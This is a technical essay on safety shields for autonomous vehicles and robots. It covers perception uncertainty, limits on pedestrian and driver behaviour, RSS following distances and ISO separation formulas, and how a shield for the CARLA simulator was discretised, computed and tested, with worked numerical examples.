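Even the promised 95% requires the images in operation to resemble those in the calibration set. Formally, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The 95% is also an average over all images. Suppose that 90% of the calibration images come from the middle of the taxiway, where the sets contain the true state 99% of the time, and 10% come from the edge, where they contain it only 60% of the time. The average is just over 95%, but a controller that keeps to the edge would receive a set that doesn't contain the true state 40% of the time.

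The shield changes where the robot goes, so it can break this assumption even if the camera and the weather stay the same. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest collecting new calibration images with the shielded robot and repeating the process. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each state. The rate at which the network mistakes the edge for the middle does not depend on how often the aircraft is at the edge. The paper uses labelled images to compute a confidence interval for each rate, so the model still allows for mistakes that never occurred in those images. If the network never made a certain mistake in 100 images, the 95% interval for that mistake's rate still reaches 3.6%. With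 1,000 images, it reaches 0.37%.

At each step, the shield calculates the probability of each state from the readings and actions so far. Because the error rates are known only within intervals, it gets a range of probabilities and must account for all of them. Suppose steering left is safe everywhere except at the left edge. The shield of Carr and colleagues blocks it if there is any chance that the aircraft is at that edge. The shield of Scarbro and Mangal, with a threshold of 95%, allows it if the chance of being at the edge is at most 5% for every combination of error rates within the intervals.

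They tested the method on four problems, including aircraft taxiing, and found it most useful as a middle ground between shields that treated the estimated error rates as exact, which were too optimistic, and the shield of Carr and colleagues, which was sometimes too restrictive to be usable. However, the method is computationally demanding. The version with the full guarantee did not scale to their largest models, and a faster version based on sampling lacks that guarantee. The method also requires an exact model of how the aircraft moves.

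The intervals give only limited protection if the error rates change. Images collected on dry days are little help in estimating how often the network confuses two states in heavy rain. Adding more dry-day images would narrow the intervals around error rates that are wrong for heavy rain.

### Errors that no shield can repair

All of these methods fail if the true state is missing from the model or if a faulty reading looks normal. Suppose the tank's gauge freezes at 50 litres while the valve is open. The model allows inflow and outflow to both be 1 litre a second, so a constant reading is consistent with it, and the shield lets the valve stay open while the tank fills. At the highest inflow and no outflow, the tank is full after 25 seconds. Only a second source of information, such as an overflow switch, could reveal the fault.

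It is more serious if the sensors never detect an object. For a simulated car park, Cano Córdoba creates a separate shield for each pedestrian the car detects nearby. If the car does not detect someone, there is no shield for that person, and the other shields may allow the car to drive straight at that person.

The model can account for pedestrians hidden by an obstacle, such as someone who might step out from behind a parked van, because the car's sensors show which areas are out of sight. But when a detector misses someone in plain view, nothing indicates the error. To cover that case, the model would have to include a possible pedestrian in every apparently empty space ahead of the car, and the shield would let the car do little except stand still.

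## How can a shield allow for unpredictable people?

People react to the machine, whereas the error of a water gauge does not depend on what the shield does. If a car brakes whenever someone approaches the kerb, pedestrians may learn that they can walk out in front of it, and a model fitted to their earlier behaviour will then be wrong. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes a related point about testing in simulators. Even if a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software almost perfectly, it may not reproduce how human drivers react when the next version makes a rare manoeuvre that confuses them.

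People also follow rules most of the time. Oncoming drivers nearly always keep to their side of the road, and a car that could not rely on this could hardly use a two-way street. Some drivers cross the line, but there is no agreed figure for how often, because it depends on the driver, the road and the surrounding traffic. An absolute guarantee needs only a limit on what a person might do, not how often they do it, and engineers choose very different limits.

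### Physical limits only

The most cautious model lets a person move in any direction at any moment, up to a maximum speed. After t seconds, someone with a top speed of v may be anywhere within a circle of radius v · t. The engineer does not have to know where people are going or whether they have seen the car. The pedestrians in Cano Córdoba's simulator follow a model of this kind, with a top speed of 2 m/s.

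Suppose a car has to pass someone standing 2 metres from its lane. The car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s². To be certain of not hitting them, it must be going slowly enough to stop before they can reach the lane. The table shows the effect of different limits on the person's speed. Apart from the simulator's, the limits are maximum speeds from a literature review that IEEE (2022), an engineers' association, summarises in an overview of its standard for automated driving.

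| Assumed top speed | Basis | Time to reach the lane | Fastest the car may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s | walking, in a laboratory | 1.1 s | 11 km/h |
| 2.0 m/s | Cano Córdoba's simulator | 1.0 s | 9 km/h |
| 4.0 m/s | jogging, in a laboratory | 0.5 s | it may not pass |
| 4.6 m/s | jaywalking at an intersection | 0.4 s | it may not pass |

The review also lists a runner at 12.4 m/s, which is about as fast as the best sprinters have ever run. A limit that covered everyone would have to be that high.

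Physical limits therefore give the strongest guarantee but leave a car little freedom on any street with a pavement, and may leave it none on a highway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by other cars. It cannot stop one of them from driving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

### Speeds set by safety standards

Engineers who install machines in factories do not have to choose a walking speed themselves. The international standard ISO 13855 specifies how far a light curtain or similar detector must be from a dangerous machine, so that the machine stops before anyone reaches it. The current edition came into force in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the main formula:

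S = K · T + D + Z

The required distance S is the person's assumed speed K multiplied by the time T from detection to standstill, plus two allowances, D and Z. D allows for how far someone can reach past the detector, and Z for complications such as measurement error or weakening brakes. K is 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a hand or arm. If the calculation with 2 m/s gives more than 500 mm, the engineer may repeat it with 1.6 m/s, but the distance must still be at least 500 mm. For a machine that stops in 0.28 seconds, ignoring D and Z, the calculation gives 560 mm at the higher speed and 448 mm at the lower one, so the required distance is 500 mm.

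The 2024 edition also covers machines that move towards the person, by adding the distance the machine travels before it stops. Take a mobile robot that drives at 1 m/s, responds in 0.1 seconds and then brakes to a stop in half a second. It travels 0.35 metres in that time, while a walking person covers 0.96 metres. The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is 1.31 metres plus D and Z away. Robots that share a workspace with people can recalculate this distance continuously and slow down as someone approaches. This mode, called speed and separation monitoring, is now part of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

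People can easily exceed these speeds. One study in IEEE's review found an average of 1.93 m/s at a crosswalk. ISO (2010) described the speeds in the previous edition as proven in practical experience, but stated that the edition did not consider running, jumping or falling. A worker who ran towards the mobile robot at 4 m/s could cover 2.4 metres in the 0.6 seconds it needs to stop, so the robot would still be moving when they collided. An employer can reduce this risk by training staff and forbidding them to run, but nobody can do this with the public on a street.

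### Traffic rules and responsibility

Because a car on the road cannot rule out every collision, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues change the safety specification. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires that the car never causes a collision, and that it can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm other people. It has five rules:

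1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

To turn the first rule into a distance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the car in front may brake at any moment, but no harder than a fixed limit. They also assume the worst about the car behind. It accelerates for the whole of its response time and then brakes only as hard as it has promised to. The required gap is the distance the rear car travels before it stops, minus the distance the front car travels before it stops:

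d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_own) − v_f² / (2 · b_lead)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_own is its minimum braking afterwards, and b_lead is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 21 metres while it responds, reaching 22 m/s, and another 60.5 metres while it brakes. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The next table changes one parameter at a time.

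| Change | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.3 seconds | 34.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |

In this example, the required gap depends more on the rear car's abilities, which its manufacturer can measure, than on the assumption about the driver in front. Allowing for a front car that stops instantly adds 25 metres to the gap. If all cars are 4.5 metres long and keep the required gap, this reduces a lane's capacity from about 1,180 to 840 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

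The rule works like a shield. As long as the gap is large enough, the car may drive freely within the acceleration limit. When the gap becomes too small, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is large enough again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap shrinks to the required distance, the formula ensures that braking as prescribed prevents a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) mentions earlier work that used RSS as a mask on the actions of a reinforcement learning agent.

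The guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than the limit. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the gap is 56.5 metres, the rear car may hit it at about 6 m/s, but only if the rear car also accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes as gently as the model permits. If the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 4, it stops 7 metres short. When one assumption in the formula fails, the caution in the others can make up for it, but the proof does not establish how often this will happen.

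The assumption about the car's own brakes can also be wrong. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that a change in the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even though every car has followed the rules. Suppose the front car has just crossed a patch of ice and brakes on dry road, while the rear car is still on the ice and can brake at only 2 m/s². The rear car needs a gap of 117 metres but has only 56.5.

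Set-based prediction applies the same idea of responsibility to all the places that other road users might reach. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes how Althoff and colleagues calculate these areas but leave out behaviour that would make the other person solely responsible for an accident. The automated car then plans a path that avoids the remaining areas. Either approach can guarantee that the car will not cause a collision in the next second or two, but the car can still be in one, for example if an oncoming driver falls asleep and drifts across the centre line.

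### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because a car cannot determine how hard the vehicle in front can brake. Regulators have set few of them so far, and in early 2022 IEEE could find only two precedents. A United Nations regulation on automatic lane keeping classes any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German regulation permits the assumption that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

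IEEE 2846, a standard published that April, lists the quantities for which a developer has to assume limits in each of a set of common situations. When a car follows another vehicle, the developer has to assume a limit on how hard that vehicle can brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the developer needs limits on speed, change of direction and response time. The standard does not supply values for these limits, but a companion document from 2024 gives guidance on finding them. IEEE's working group warns that complying with either document does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction.

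The limits are supposed to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as being technically possible and having a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. A developer who uses this definition has to consider probability again to decide which possible behaviour is too rare to count. This is similar to choosing the cut-off for sensor noise in the previous section, but engineers have much less data on rare human behaviour than on a sensor they can test on a bench.

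Some researchers take their values from driving customs. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses RSS to find dangerous situations in highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The response time is 0.6 seconds, the maximum acceleration is 5 m/s², and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The paper sets the rear car's braking at 6 m/s² so that the required gap roughly matches a German rule of thumb, which says the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the formula gives 48 metres and the rule of thumb gives 50. At 130 km/h, they give 69 and 65.

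With these values, the required gap at 20 m/s is 32 metres, compared with 56.5 in the example above. Both sets of values use the same braking for the front car but different assumptions about the rear car. Agreement with a rule of thumb is also weak evidence of safety, because the rule describes how drivers are supposed to behave, and some cars in the same recordings drive closer together than the formula permits.

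Other projects estimate the values from recorded driving. Huang, Elli and colleagues, who calibrated RSS in this way, note that researchers have not fully explored how such safety measures relate to everyday driving. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a system that forecasts the movements of road users and infers their acceleration and braking limits from their past trajectories, partly to make the limits less cautious. Ordinary driving contains few emergencies, so an estimate based on it can be much lower than the limit an absolute guarantee needs. If the hardest braking in a recording is 5 m/s², the drivers may be able to brake harder, but the recording does not show how much harder.

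### Predictions that widen

A robot can also start with a narrow prediction and widen it when a person does something unexpected. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed such a method in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their robot assumes that people tend to choose moves that bring them efficiently to a goal. In a simplified form, the probability of a move u is proportional to:

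exp(β · Q(u))

Q(u) measures how well a move u serves the presumed goal, and β measures how closely the person follows the model. The person nearly always makes the best move when β is high, and is equally likely to make any move when β is zero. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of β after each step it observes.

Suppose a person can step ahead, diagonally or sideways, with Q values of 0, −1 and −2. The robot considers only two values of β, 3 and 0, and initially gives them equal probability. After the person has taken three steps ahead, the robot gives β = 3 a probability of 96% and a sideways step a probability of 1.6%. The person then steps sideways, perhaps to avoid a spill on the floor that is missing from the robot's model. The probability that β is 3 drops to 14%, and the probability of another sideways step rises to 29%. The robot therefore has to keep further away,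 although its model still doesn't explain why the person turned.

The prediction widens only after the person does something unexpected, so if the robot is already close when the person first steps sideways, the new estimate may come too late. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the method limits the predicted chance of a collision. It depends on the model's list of possible moves, and a person who suddenly runs may be making a move that the model does not include at any value of β.

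An engineer could try something similar without probabilities by having the shield rely on traffic rules until someone breaks one, then switch to physical limits. Such a shield cannot both guarantee safety against every physically possible move and be less cautious than a shield that uses physical limits from the start. To guarantee that it survives the first violation, the agent must already have chosen an action after which every physically possible move leads to a state that is winning under physical limits. But a state with such an action is, by definition, itself winning under physical limits. The switching shield therefore allows extra freedom only in states where the first violation could already be fatal. Switching still helps in the many cases where someone breaks a rule far enough away for the car to respond.

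### Workers who make mistakes

The least cautious models assume that people mean well but make errors. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) uses this assumption for a work cell at a British company, where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder take turns on the same workpiece. A range finder and a light barrier detect the operator. The safety controller can stop the machines, slow them down or tell the operator to leave, and it can resume work when the danger has passed.

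The cell is modeled as an MDP. There is a 10% chance that the operator enters despite knowing that the robot and welder are active. The range finder has a 5% chance of missing the entry. If the controller does not respond in time, there is a 20% chance of an accident. If these chances are independent, the probability of an undetected entry that ends in an accident is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 1,000, each time the operator has the opportunity to enter.

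The numbers are best guesses, because Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from an industrial application. A companion paper, *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020), models the same work cell with an operator who enters in 20% of cases where entry is forbidden and 90% of cases where it is permitted. Using the 20% figure doubles the estimate to 1 in 500. Anyone certifying the work cell would have to find out which figure is closer to the truth, and whether tired operators make more errors at the end of a shift.

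The model also leaves some of the operator's decisions open, assigning them no probability. In a safety game, the environment would make these decisions as harmful as possible. Gleirscher and Calinescu instead let the software choose them together with the controller's decisions, so that both serve the same objective. They argue that occupational safety presumes trained operators who do not act maliciously, which suggests "friendly environments" with realistic human errors.

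This choice affected the results. Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven versions of the model with increasing numbers of hazards, and calculated the probability of returning from each hazardous state to a safe one without an accident. When the objective concerned only the controller's own actions, this probability was 100% for every hazardous state in six of the seven versions. When the objective was productivity, four versions had at least one hazardous state from which an accident was certain, because rewarding the operator and machines for getting on with the work competed with safety. A result of 100% therefore holds for an operator who behaves as the software chose, so it does not cover one who hurries. To allow for malicious operators, Gleirscher and Calinescu would like to explore computing the controller's policy while the cell is running.

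### When the robot finds no permitted path

Relaxed assumptions about people are attractive partly because strict ones can stop a robot from moving at all. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. It can arise when a robot predicts where each pedestrian might go and then looks for a path around all the predictions. The further ahead the robot predicts, the larger the area where each person might be. In a dense crowd, the predictions eventually block every path, and the robot stops or makes a pointless detour.

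Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate predictions of each individual would not solve the problem. If two people walk side by side towards a robot in a narrow corridor, they leave it no room to pass, even if it knows exactly where each would walk in its absence. In practice, they would probably make room. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the people and the robot jointly, so that the robot can plan for them all to adjust to each other. Trautman and other colleagues later tested this idea in a university cafeteria, where a planner that modelled cooperation behaved unsafely less often than one that did not.

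Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar assumption about drivers. They reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed, because such a car would block traffic in most societies. But a shield that relies on cooperation loses its guarantee when someone doesn't cooperate, such as a pedestrian who is looking at a phone and doesn't make room.

A shield can also require only that the robot can always stop before it reaches anyone, not that it has a clear path to its destination. Ignoring the supplements, the mobile robot in the ISO example may keep driving at 1 m/s until a person is 1.31 metres away. In a crowd with one person for every 5.4 square metres, there is on average one person within that distance, so the robot would often have to stop. At 0.2 m/s, with the same response time and brakes, it can stop in 0.2 seconds, and the distance falls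 to 0.35 metres. The robot can then move slowly through a much denser crowd without assuming that anyone will make room, as long as nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s.

This solution works only if standing still is safe. That is usually true of a slow robot in a corridor, but a car that stops on a highway may be hit from behind, and a hovering drone has to land before its battery runs out.

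## How is a conservative model fitted, and where does the labour go?

Every assumption about brakes, sensors and people has to become a number in the model. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, chose such numbers for CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. They modified the simulator's standard driving software to drive more recklessly, then computed one shield for a crossing without traffic lights, where another car approaches at the same time, and one for a crosswalk with pedestrians. Cano Córdoba describes the same experiments in more detail in his thesis.

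The simulator's cars move continuously, but a safety game needs a finite list of states, so the team wrote a simplified model by hand and tried to make it cautious. Adding outcomes to the model is reliably cautious, because the shield then has to handle more possibilities. If the engineer instead replaces one outcome with another that looks worse, they need a separate argument that it is worse in every situation.

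### Choosing what to track

The crossing model has four state variables: each car's distance from the crossing and its speed. It leaves out steering, the slope of the road, the grip of the tyres and everything else. Leaving something out is harmless only if the rest of the model covers its effects. On a 5% downhill slope, for example, gravity reduces a car's braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². The model does not need a variable for the slope if it assumes braking no stronger than a car can achieve on the steepest descent on the route.

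Engineers have a strong reason to leave things out of the model, because each added car multiplies the number of combinations it has to cover. One car has 51 possible distances and 21 possible speeds, which makes 1,071 combinations. Two cars have about 1.15 million, and a third would bring the total to 1.2 billion.

The separate shields for each pedestrian in Cano Córdoba's simulated car park avoid this growth, but they may have no safe action in common. The car might have to accelerate to avoid one pedestrian and brake to avoid another. He never saw this in his experiments, and explains that hard braking is typically safe at low speeds wherever the pedestrians are. This is plausible for a car park, but the games do not prove it, and it would need checking again on a faster road.

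In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) discuss the same decision for their tool, which computes shields for systems with continuous motion. The user can omit variables, but the tool then holds each one at a fixed value throughout the computation. They warn that a bad choice can make the shield invalid. As a rule of thumb, they suggest omitting a variable if it has the same value every time the agent acts, or if it only records performance, such as energy use.

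### Choosing the grid

The crossing model records distances from 0 to 100 metres in intervals of 2 metres, and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s in intervals of 1 m/s. In each half-second step of the game, a car can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², or coast.

Half a second of braking or accelerating changes the speed by 1 m/s, which is exactly one speed interval. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 100 metres to stop, which is exactly the range of distances.

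The movements fit the grid less well. In one step, a car with speed v and acceleration a covers this distance, where Δt is half a second:

v · Δt + ½ · a · Δt²

A car coasting at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres, so if it starts at a grid point, it ends up between two grid points. A coasting car lands on a grid point only if its speed is a multiple of 4 m/s. A car that accelerates or brakes covers a quarter of a metre more or less than a coasting one, so it misses the grid points at almost every speed.

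The simplest solution is to round each result to the nearest grid point, but this distorts the motion. A car coasting at 3 m/s would advance 2 metres per step, as if it were driving at 4 m/s. A car moving at 1 m/s would cover half a metre per step, which rounds to zero, so in the model it would never reach the crossing.

Rounding can also remove the true outcome from the model. A car recorded at 10 metres may be anywhere between 9 and 11 metres from the crossing. After coasting at 3 m/s for one step, it is between 7.5 and 9.5 metres away. Most of that range rounds to 8 metres, but the part above 9 rounds to 10. A model that keeps only the 8-metre outcome is wrong for a quarter of the possible starting positions. The shield may then allow an action that is safe only if the car has moved to the next grid point.

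Cano Córdoba does not specify how his game treats results that fall between grid points, but he reports discretisation errors, which come from replacing continuous quantities with a grid. He expects a finer grid to make them negligible. With intervals of 0.25 metres, every movement in this model would end exactly on a grid point, but the number of combinations would rise from 1.15 million to 71 million. Real cars would still have positions and speeds between the grid values.

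### Keeping every possible outcome

A more reliable method treats each state as a small region, called a cell, instead of a point. Brorholt and colleagues define a game in which one cell leads to another if some point in the first can lead to some point in the second. They state a theorem that a shield for this game also keeps the continuous system safe.

For example, one cell contains distances of 10 to 12 metres from the crossing and speeds of 3 to 4 m/s. A coasting car in this cell travels 1.5 to 2 metres in one step, so it ends up 8 to 10.5 metres away. The model therefore needs two outcomes for coasting, since the car may move to the 8-to-10-metre cell or stay in its current one. If the car accelerates, it ends up 7.75 to 10.25 metres away, so the model also needs the 6-to-8-metre cell as an outcome.

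This method makes the shield more cautious because the game doesn't record where in the cell the car was. The environment may choose "stays in the cell" at every step, so the model includes a car that drives at 3 m/s forever without leaving the cell. A real car would leave after at most two steps. Smaller cells allow fewer of these impossible paths but make the game larger.

For cars that move according to a simple formula, an engineer can calculate the reachable cells exactly, as above. This isn't possible for every system, so the tool built by Brorholt and colleagues estimates them by simulation. It places a regular grid of starting points in each cell, simulates each action from each point, and records the cells where the runs end. Four points along each of two dimensions, with one run per point, make 16 runs for each action. If a dangerous event occurs once in a thousand runs, 16 runs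 will miss it 98% of the time, and ten times as many will still miss it 85% of the time. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can miss rare behaviour, and they let the user set the number of repetitions.

Any outcome that happens not to occur in the simulations becomes impossible in the game. Sampling therefore has the same effect as cutting off a sensor's error distribution, except that nobody chooses the cut-off explicitly.

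A shorter time step doesn't necessarily help. With a step of 0.1 seconds on the same 2-metre grid, a car at 9 m/s would cover 0.9 metres, and rounding to the nearest grid point would put it back where it started. If the model used cells instead, a shorter step would mean more steps at which the car could stay in the same cell. The engineer has to refine the grid and the time step together.

The modeller must also decide how to treat states outside the grid. Suppose a car at 20 m/s receives information about the other car 1.5 seconds late. It covers 30 metres before it can respond and another 100 while it brakes, so a shield for this case would need a grid that covers distances of up to 130 metres. For states outside the range, the tool of Brorholt and colleagues can report an error, treat them all as safe, treat them all as unsafe, or test a sample of them. Treating them as unsafe is the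 cautious choice. In their example, a player has to hit a ball to keep it bouncing, and the resulting shield forbids hitting the ball when it is already moving fast, because it might leave the range. Treating the same states as safe gives the player more freedom.

### Setting the brakes and the throttle

Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking. This is usually cautious for the shielded car. If the model's brakes are weaker than the car's, the shield brakes earlier than necessary, and the car stops sooner than the model predicts.

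But stopping sooner is not always safer. Suppose the shielded car is 4 metres from the middle of the crossing and drives at 6 m/s. With brakes of 2 m/s², it would need 9 metres to stop, so in the model it rolls through the crossing even under full braking. If the real brakes slow it at 4.5 m/s², it stops after exactly 4 metres, in the path of the other car. The proof does not cover a car with stronger brakes than the model allows, so the engineer needs an additional argument that stopping early does no harm.

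Overestimating the throttle is likewise cautious when the danger is that the car arrives too fast, but risky when the car has to accelerate to get out of the way. If the model overstates acceleration, the shield may let a slow car enter the crossing without enough time to clear it.

Assuming weak brakes is often wrong for the other car. Suppose that car is 20 metres from the crossing and travelling at 10 m/s. If it can brake at no more than 2 m/s², it cannot stop before the crossing and must reach it within 2.8 seconds. The shield may therefore allow its own car to drive into the crossing after 3.5 seconds. But if the other driver brakes slightly harder, at 2.5 m/s², the other car stops in the middle of the crossing after 4 seconds.

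The grid delays the discovery of this error. After half a second, the other car's speed is 8.75 m/s instead of the 9 m/s the model predicted, and both round to 9. By the time the difference is visible, the shield may have no action left that is safe according to its model, although the car's real brakes might still prevent a collision.

The other car's acceleration raises the opposite problem. The model should allow for the fastest acceleration that the other driver might choose. A limit of 2 m/s² may be high enough for the cars in the simulator, but the study of German highways in the previous section assumed accelerations of up to 5 m/s².

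Using ranges is more reliable. The engineer can let the environment determine how much deceleration the shielded car's brakes produce, from 2 to 8 m/s², and let the other car do anything from braking at 8 m/s² to accelerating at 4 m/s². With speed intervals of 1 m/s, the other car then has seven moves instead of three. According to Cano Córdoba, computation time grows in proportion to the number of environment moves, so it would slightly more than double.

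The loss of freedom is more serious. With the wider range, the other car in the example might reach the crossing after 1.5 seconds, or stop in the middle and stay there. The shielded car can no longer plan to pass just behind it. It has to remain able to stop until the other car has left the crossing.

### Describing the pedestrians and the accident

The crosswalk model records only a pedestrian's position and uses the limit described earlier, up to 1 metre in any direction per step. The grid has to be fine enough to represent this movement too. On the 2-metre grid used for the cars, a 1-metre step from one point towards the next would end halfway between them.

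Cano Córdoba defines a state as unsafe if the car is moving faster than 2 m/s, is less than 5 metres from the pedestrian, and is farther from the crosswalk than the pedestrian is. The shield therefore allows the car to approach a pedestrian at up to 2 m/s, or about 7 km/h. That may be reasonable if the car can stop almost at once at this speed, but the proof does not rule out a slow collision. A stricter definition would also prohibit contact at any speed.

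These settings determine when the car has to start braking. Suppose it drives at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian who may walk towards it at 2 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s², the car takes 4 seconds to slow to 2 m/s and covers 24 metres. The pedestrian may cover another 8 metres, and 5 metres must remain between them, so the car has to start braking when the pedestrian is 37 metres away. The table compares this with stronger brakes and delayed readings, leaving aside the effects of the grid.

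| Assumed brakes | Latest braking point, no delay | Latest reading at which it must brake, 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 37 m | 55 m |
| 4 m/s² | 21 m | 39 m |
| 8 m/s² | 13 m | 31 m |

Assuming that a car can brake at only 2 m/s², when it can really brake at 8 m/s², moves the braking point 24 metres earlier, which is more than a 1.5-second delay does.

Cano Córdoba defines a collision at the crossing as a state in which both cars are equally far from it. Taken literally, this is needlessly strict, because it includes two cars that are both 60 metres away on different roads. But it also excludes some real collisions. If one car is in the middle of the crossing and the other is 2 metres short of it, the cars overlap even though their distances differ. A fast car also covers up to 10 metres in one step, so two cars could collide between distance checks.

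An engineer could avoid these gaps by marking a state as unsafe whenever both cars may be inside the crossing at any time during the step. This requires knowing the cars' lengths and widths and the size of the crossing. A larger unsafe set is always more cautious, since it can only shrink the winning region.

### Adding the delay and solving the game

If the other car can accelerate or brake at up to *a* m/s², then *t* seconds after a reading it may be up to ½ · *a* · *t*² metres ahead of or behind the position it would have reached at a constant speed.

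| Age of the reading | Other car, at most 2 m/s² | Other car, if it brakes at 8 m/s² | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | ±0.25 m | 1 m behind | 1 m in any direction |
| 1 s | ±1 m | 4 m behind | 2 m in any direction |
| 1.5 s | ±2.25 m | 9 m behind | 3 m in any direction |

For example, a car that was 30 metres away and approaching at 10 m/s one and a half seconds ago is now between 12.75 and 17.25 metres away. At short delays, rounding to the grid adds more uncertainty than the delay does. A half-second delay makes the position uncertain by a quarter of a metre, while rounding to a 2-metre grid can shift it by up to 1 metre.

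Once the model is complete, the computer does the rest. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used an ordinary desktop processor and the delay algorithm described earlier. The computation took the following times, in seconds:

| Delay | None | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 1.5 | 13 | 48 | 167 |
| Crosswalk | 0.8 | 9 | 34 | 119 |

After the first step of delay, each further step multiplies the time by about 3.5, slightly more than the threefold growth in the number of possible action sequences. This is another reason not to shorten the time step carelessly. With steps of 0.5 seconds, a delay of 1.5 seconds is three steps and allows 27 action sequences. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it is 15 steps and allows 14 million.

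The grid also affects the computation time. If that time grows in proportion to the number of states, the 0.25-metre grid would raise the longest computation from 167 seconds to almost three hours. That is manageable if the engineer computes the shield once, but much less convenient for trying twenty different settings.

### Running the shield and adjusting the model

Cano Córdoba tested the shields in several dangerous scenarios with different starting positions and speeds, and they prevented a collision in every one. Without a delay, the car at the crossing braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, the shield intervened earlier and often switched on and off several times during one approach, because it responded to possible moves that the other car then didn't make.

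The tests also showed that the system occasionally entered states in which the shield had no action to allow. Cano Córdoba attributes this fault to discretisation errors, and no violation followed in his experiments.

States where the shield has no action left deserve attention even when no collision follows. If the car starts in the winning region and the model contains every real outcome, the shield always has an action available. So if it runs out, either the car started outside the winning region or something happened that the model excludes.

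Rounding can easily cause this. Suppose the car coasts towards the crossing at 1 m/s and rounding leaves it at the same grid point in the model. The shield allows it to coast because the model predicts no movement. After a few steps, the real car reaches the next grid point, where the shield may find that no action is safe.

Nothing worse happened, probably because the car can brake harder than the model assumes. A state that is unrecoverable with braking of 2 m/s² may be quite safe with the real brakes. The pessimistic braking assumption can therefore compensate for an optimistic error in the grid, but nobody has proved that it always does.

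The engineer also has to decide what the shield should do in such a state. Cano Córdoba leaves this undefined. Pranger and Könighofer's library computes the risk of each action, so it can fall back on the least risky one when none meets the required standard. A purely worst-case game does not rank actions by risk, so the engineer has to choose an emergency action, such as full braking, in advance.

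A test run may give the engineer reasons to adjust the model in either direction. States without a safe action suggest that the model needs a finer grid or more outcomes. A car that brakes for no apparent reason suggests that some limit is too pessimistic. Relaxing a limit is the riskier adjustment, because a collision it allows may never occur in the tests.

### What "most of the time" means for the guarantee

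Cano Córdoba writes that his model "reflects the reality most of the time" and was good enough in his experiments, but an absolute guarantee needs a model that always covers reality.

Rare exceptions add up over a drive. Suppose the model covers 99.9% of half-second steps and the exceptions are independent. About 89% of one-minute drives would then contain no exceptions, but fewer than 0.1% of one-hour drives would.

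An exception doesn't have to cause an accident. The car may still be in the winning region after an unexpected step, and the proof then applies again from that point. Even outside that region, the car may have better brakes than the model assumes, or the other driver may not behave as badly as possible. These are reasons to expect fewer accidents than exceptions. But to turn "most of the time" into a probabilistic guarantee, an engineer would have to know how often exceptions occur and how often they take the car out of the winning region.

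The CARLA experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the theory behind the shields does. They show that the method can handle a detailed simulator and that one set of cautious settings prevented collisions in the scenarios tested, but not that the shielded car can never collide, even within the simulator.

### Which work has to be repeated

Solving the game took less than three minutes of computer time. Most of the human work is deciding what the game should contain, and a change in the application can mean revisiting many of these decisions.

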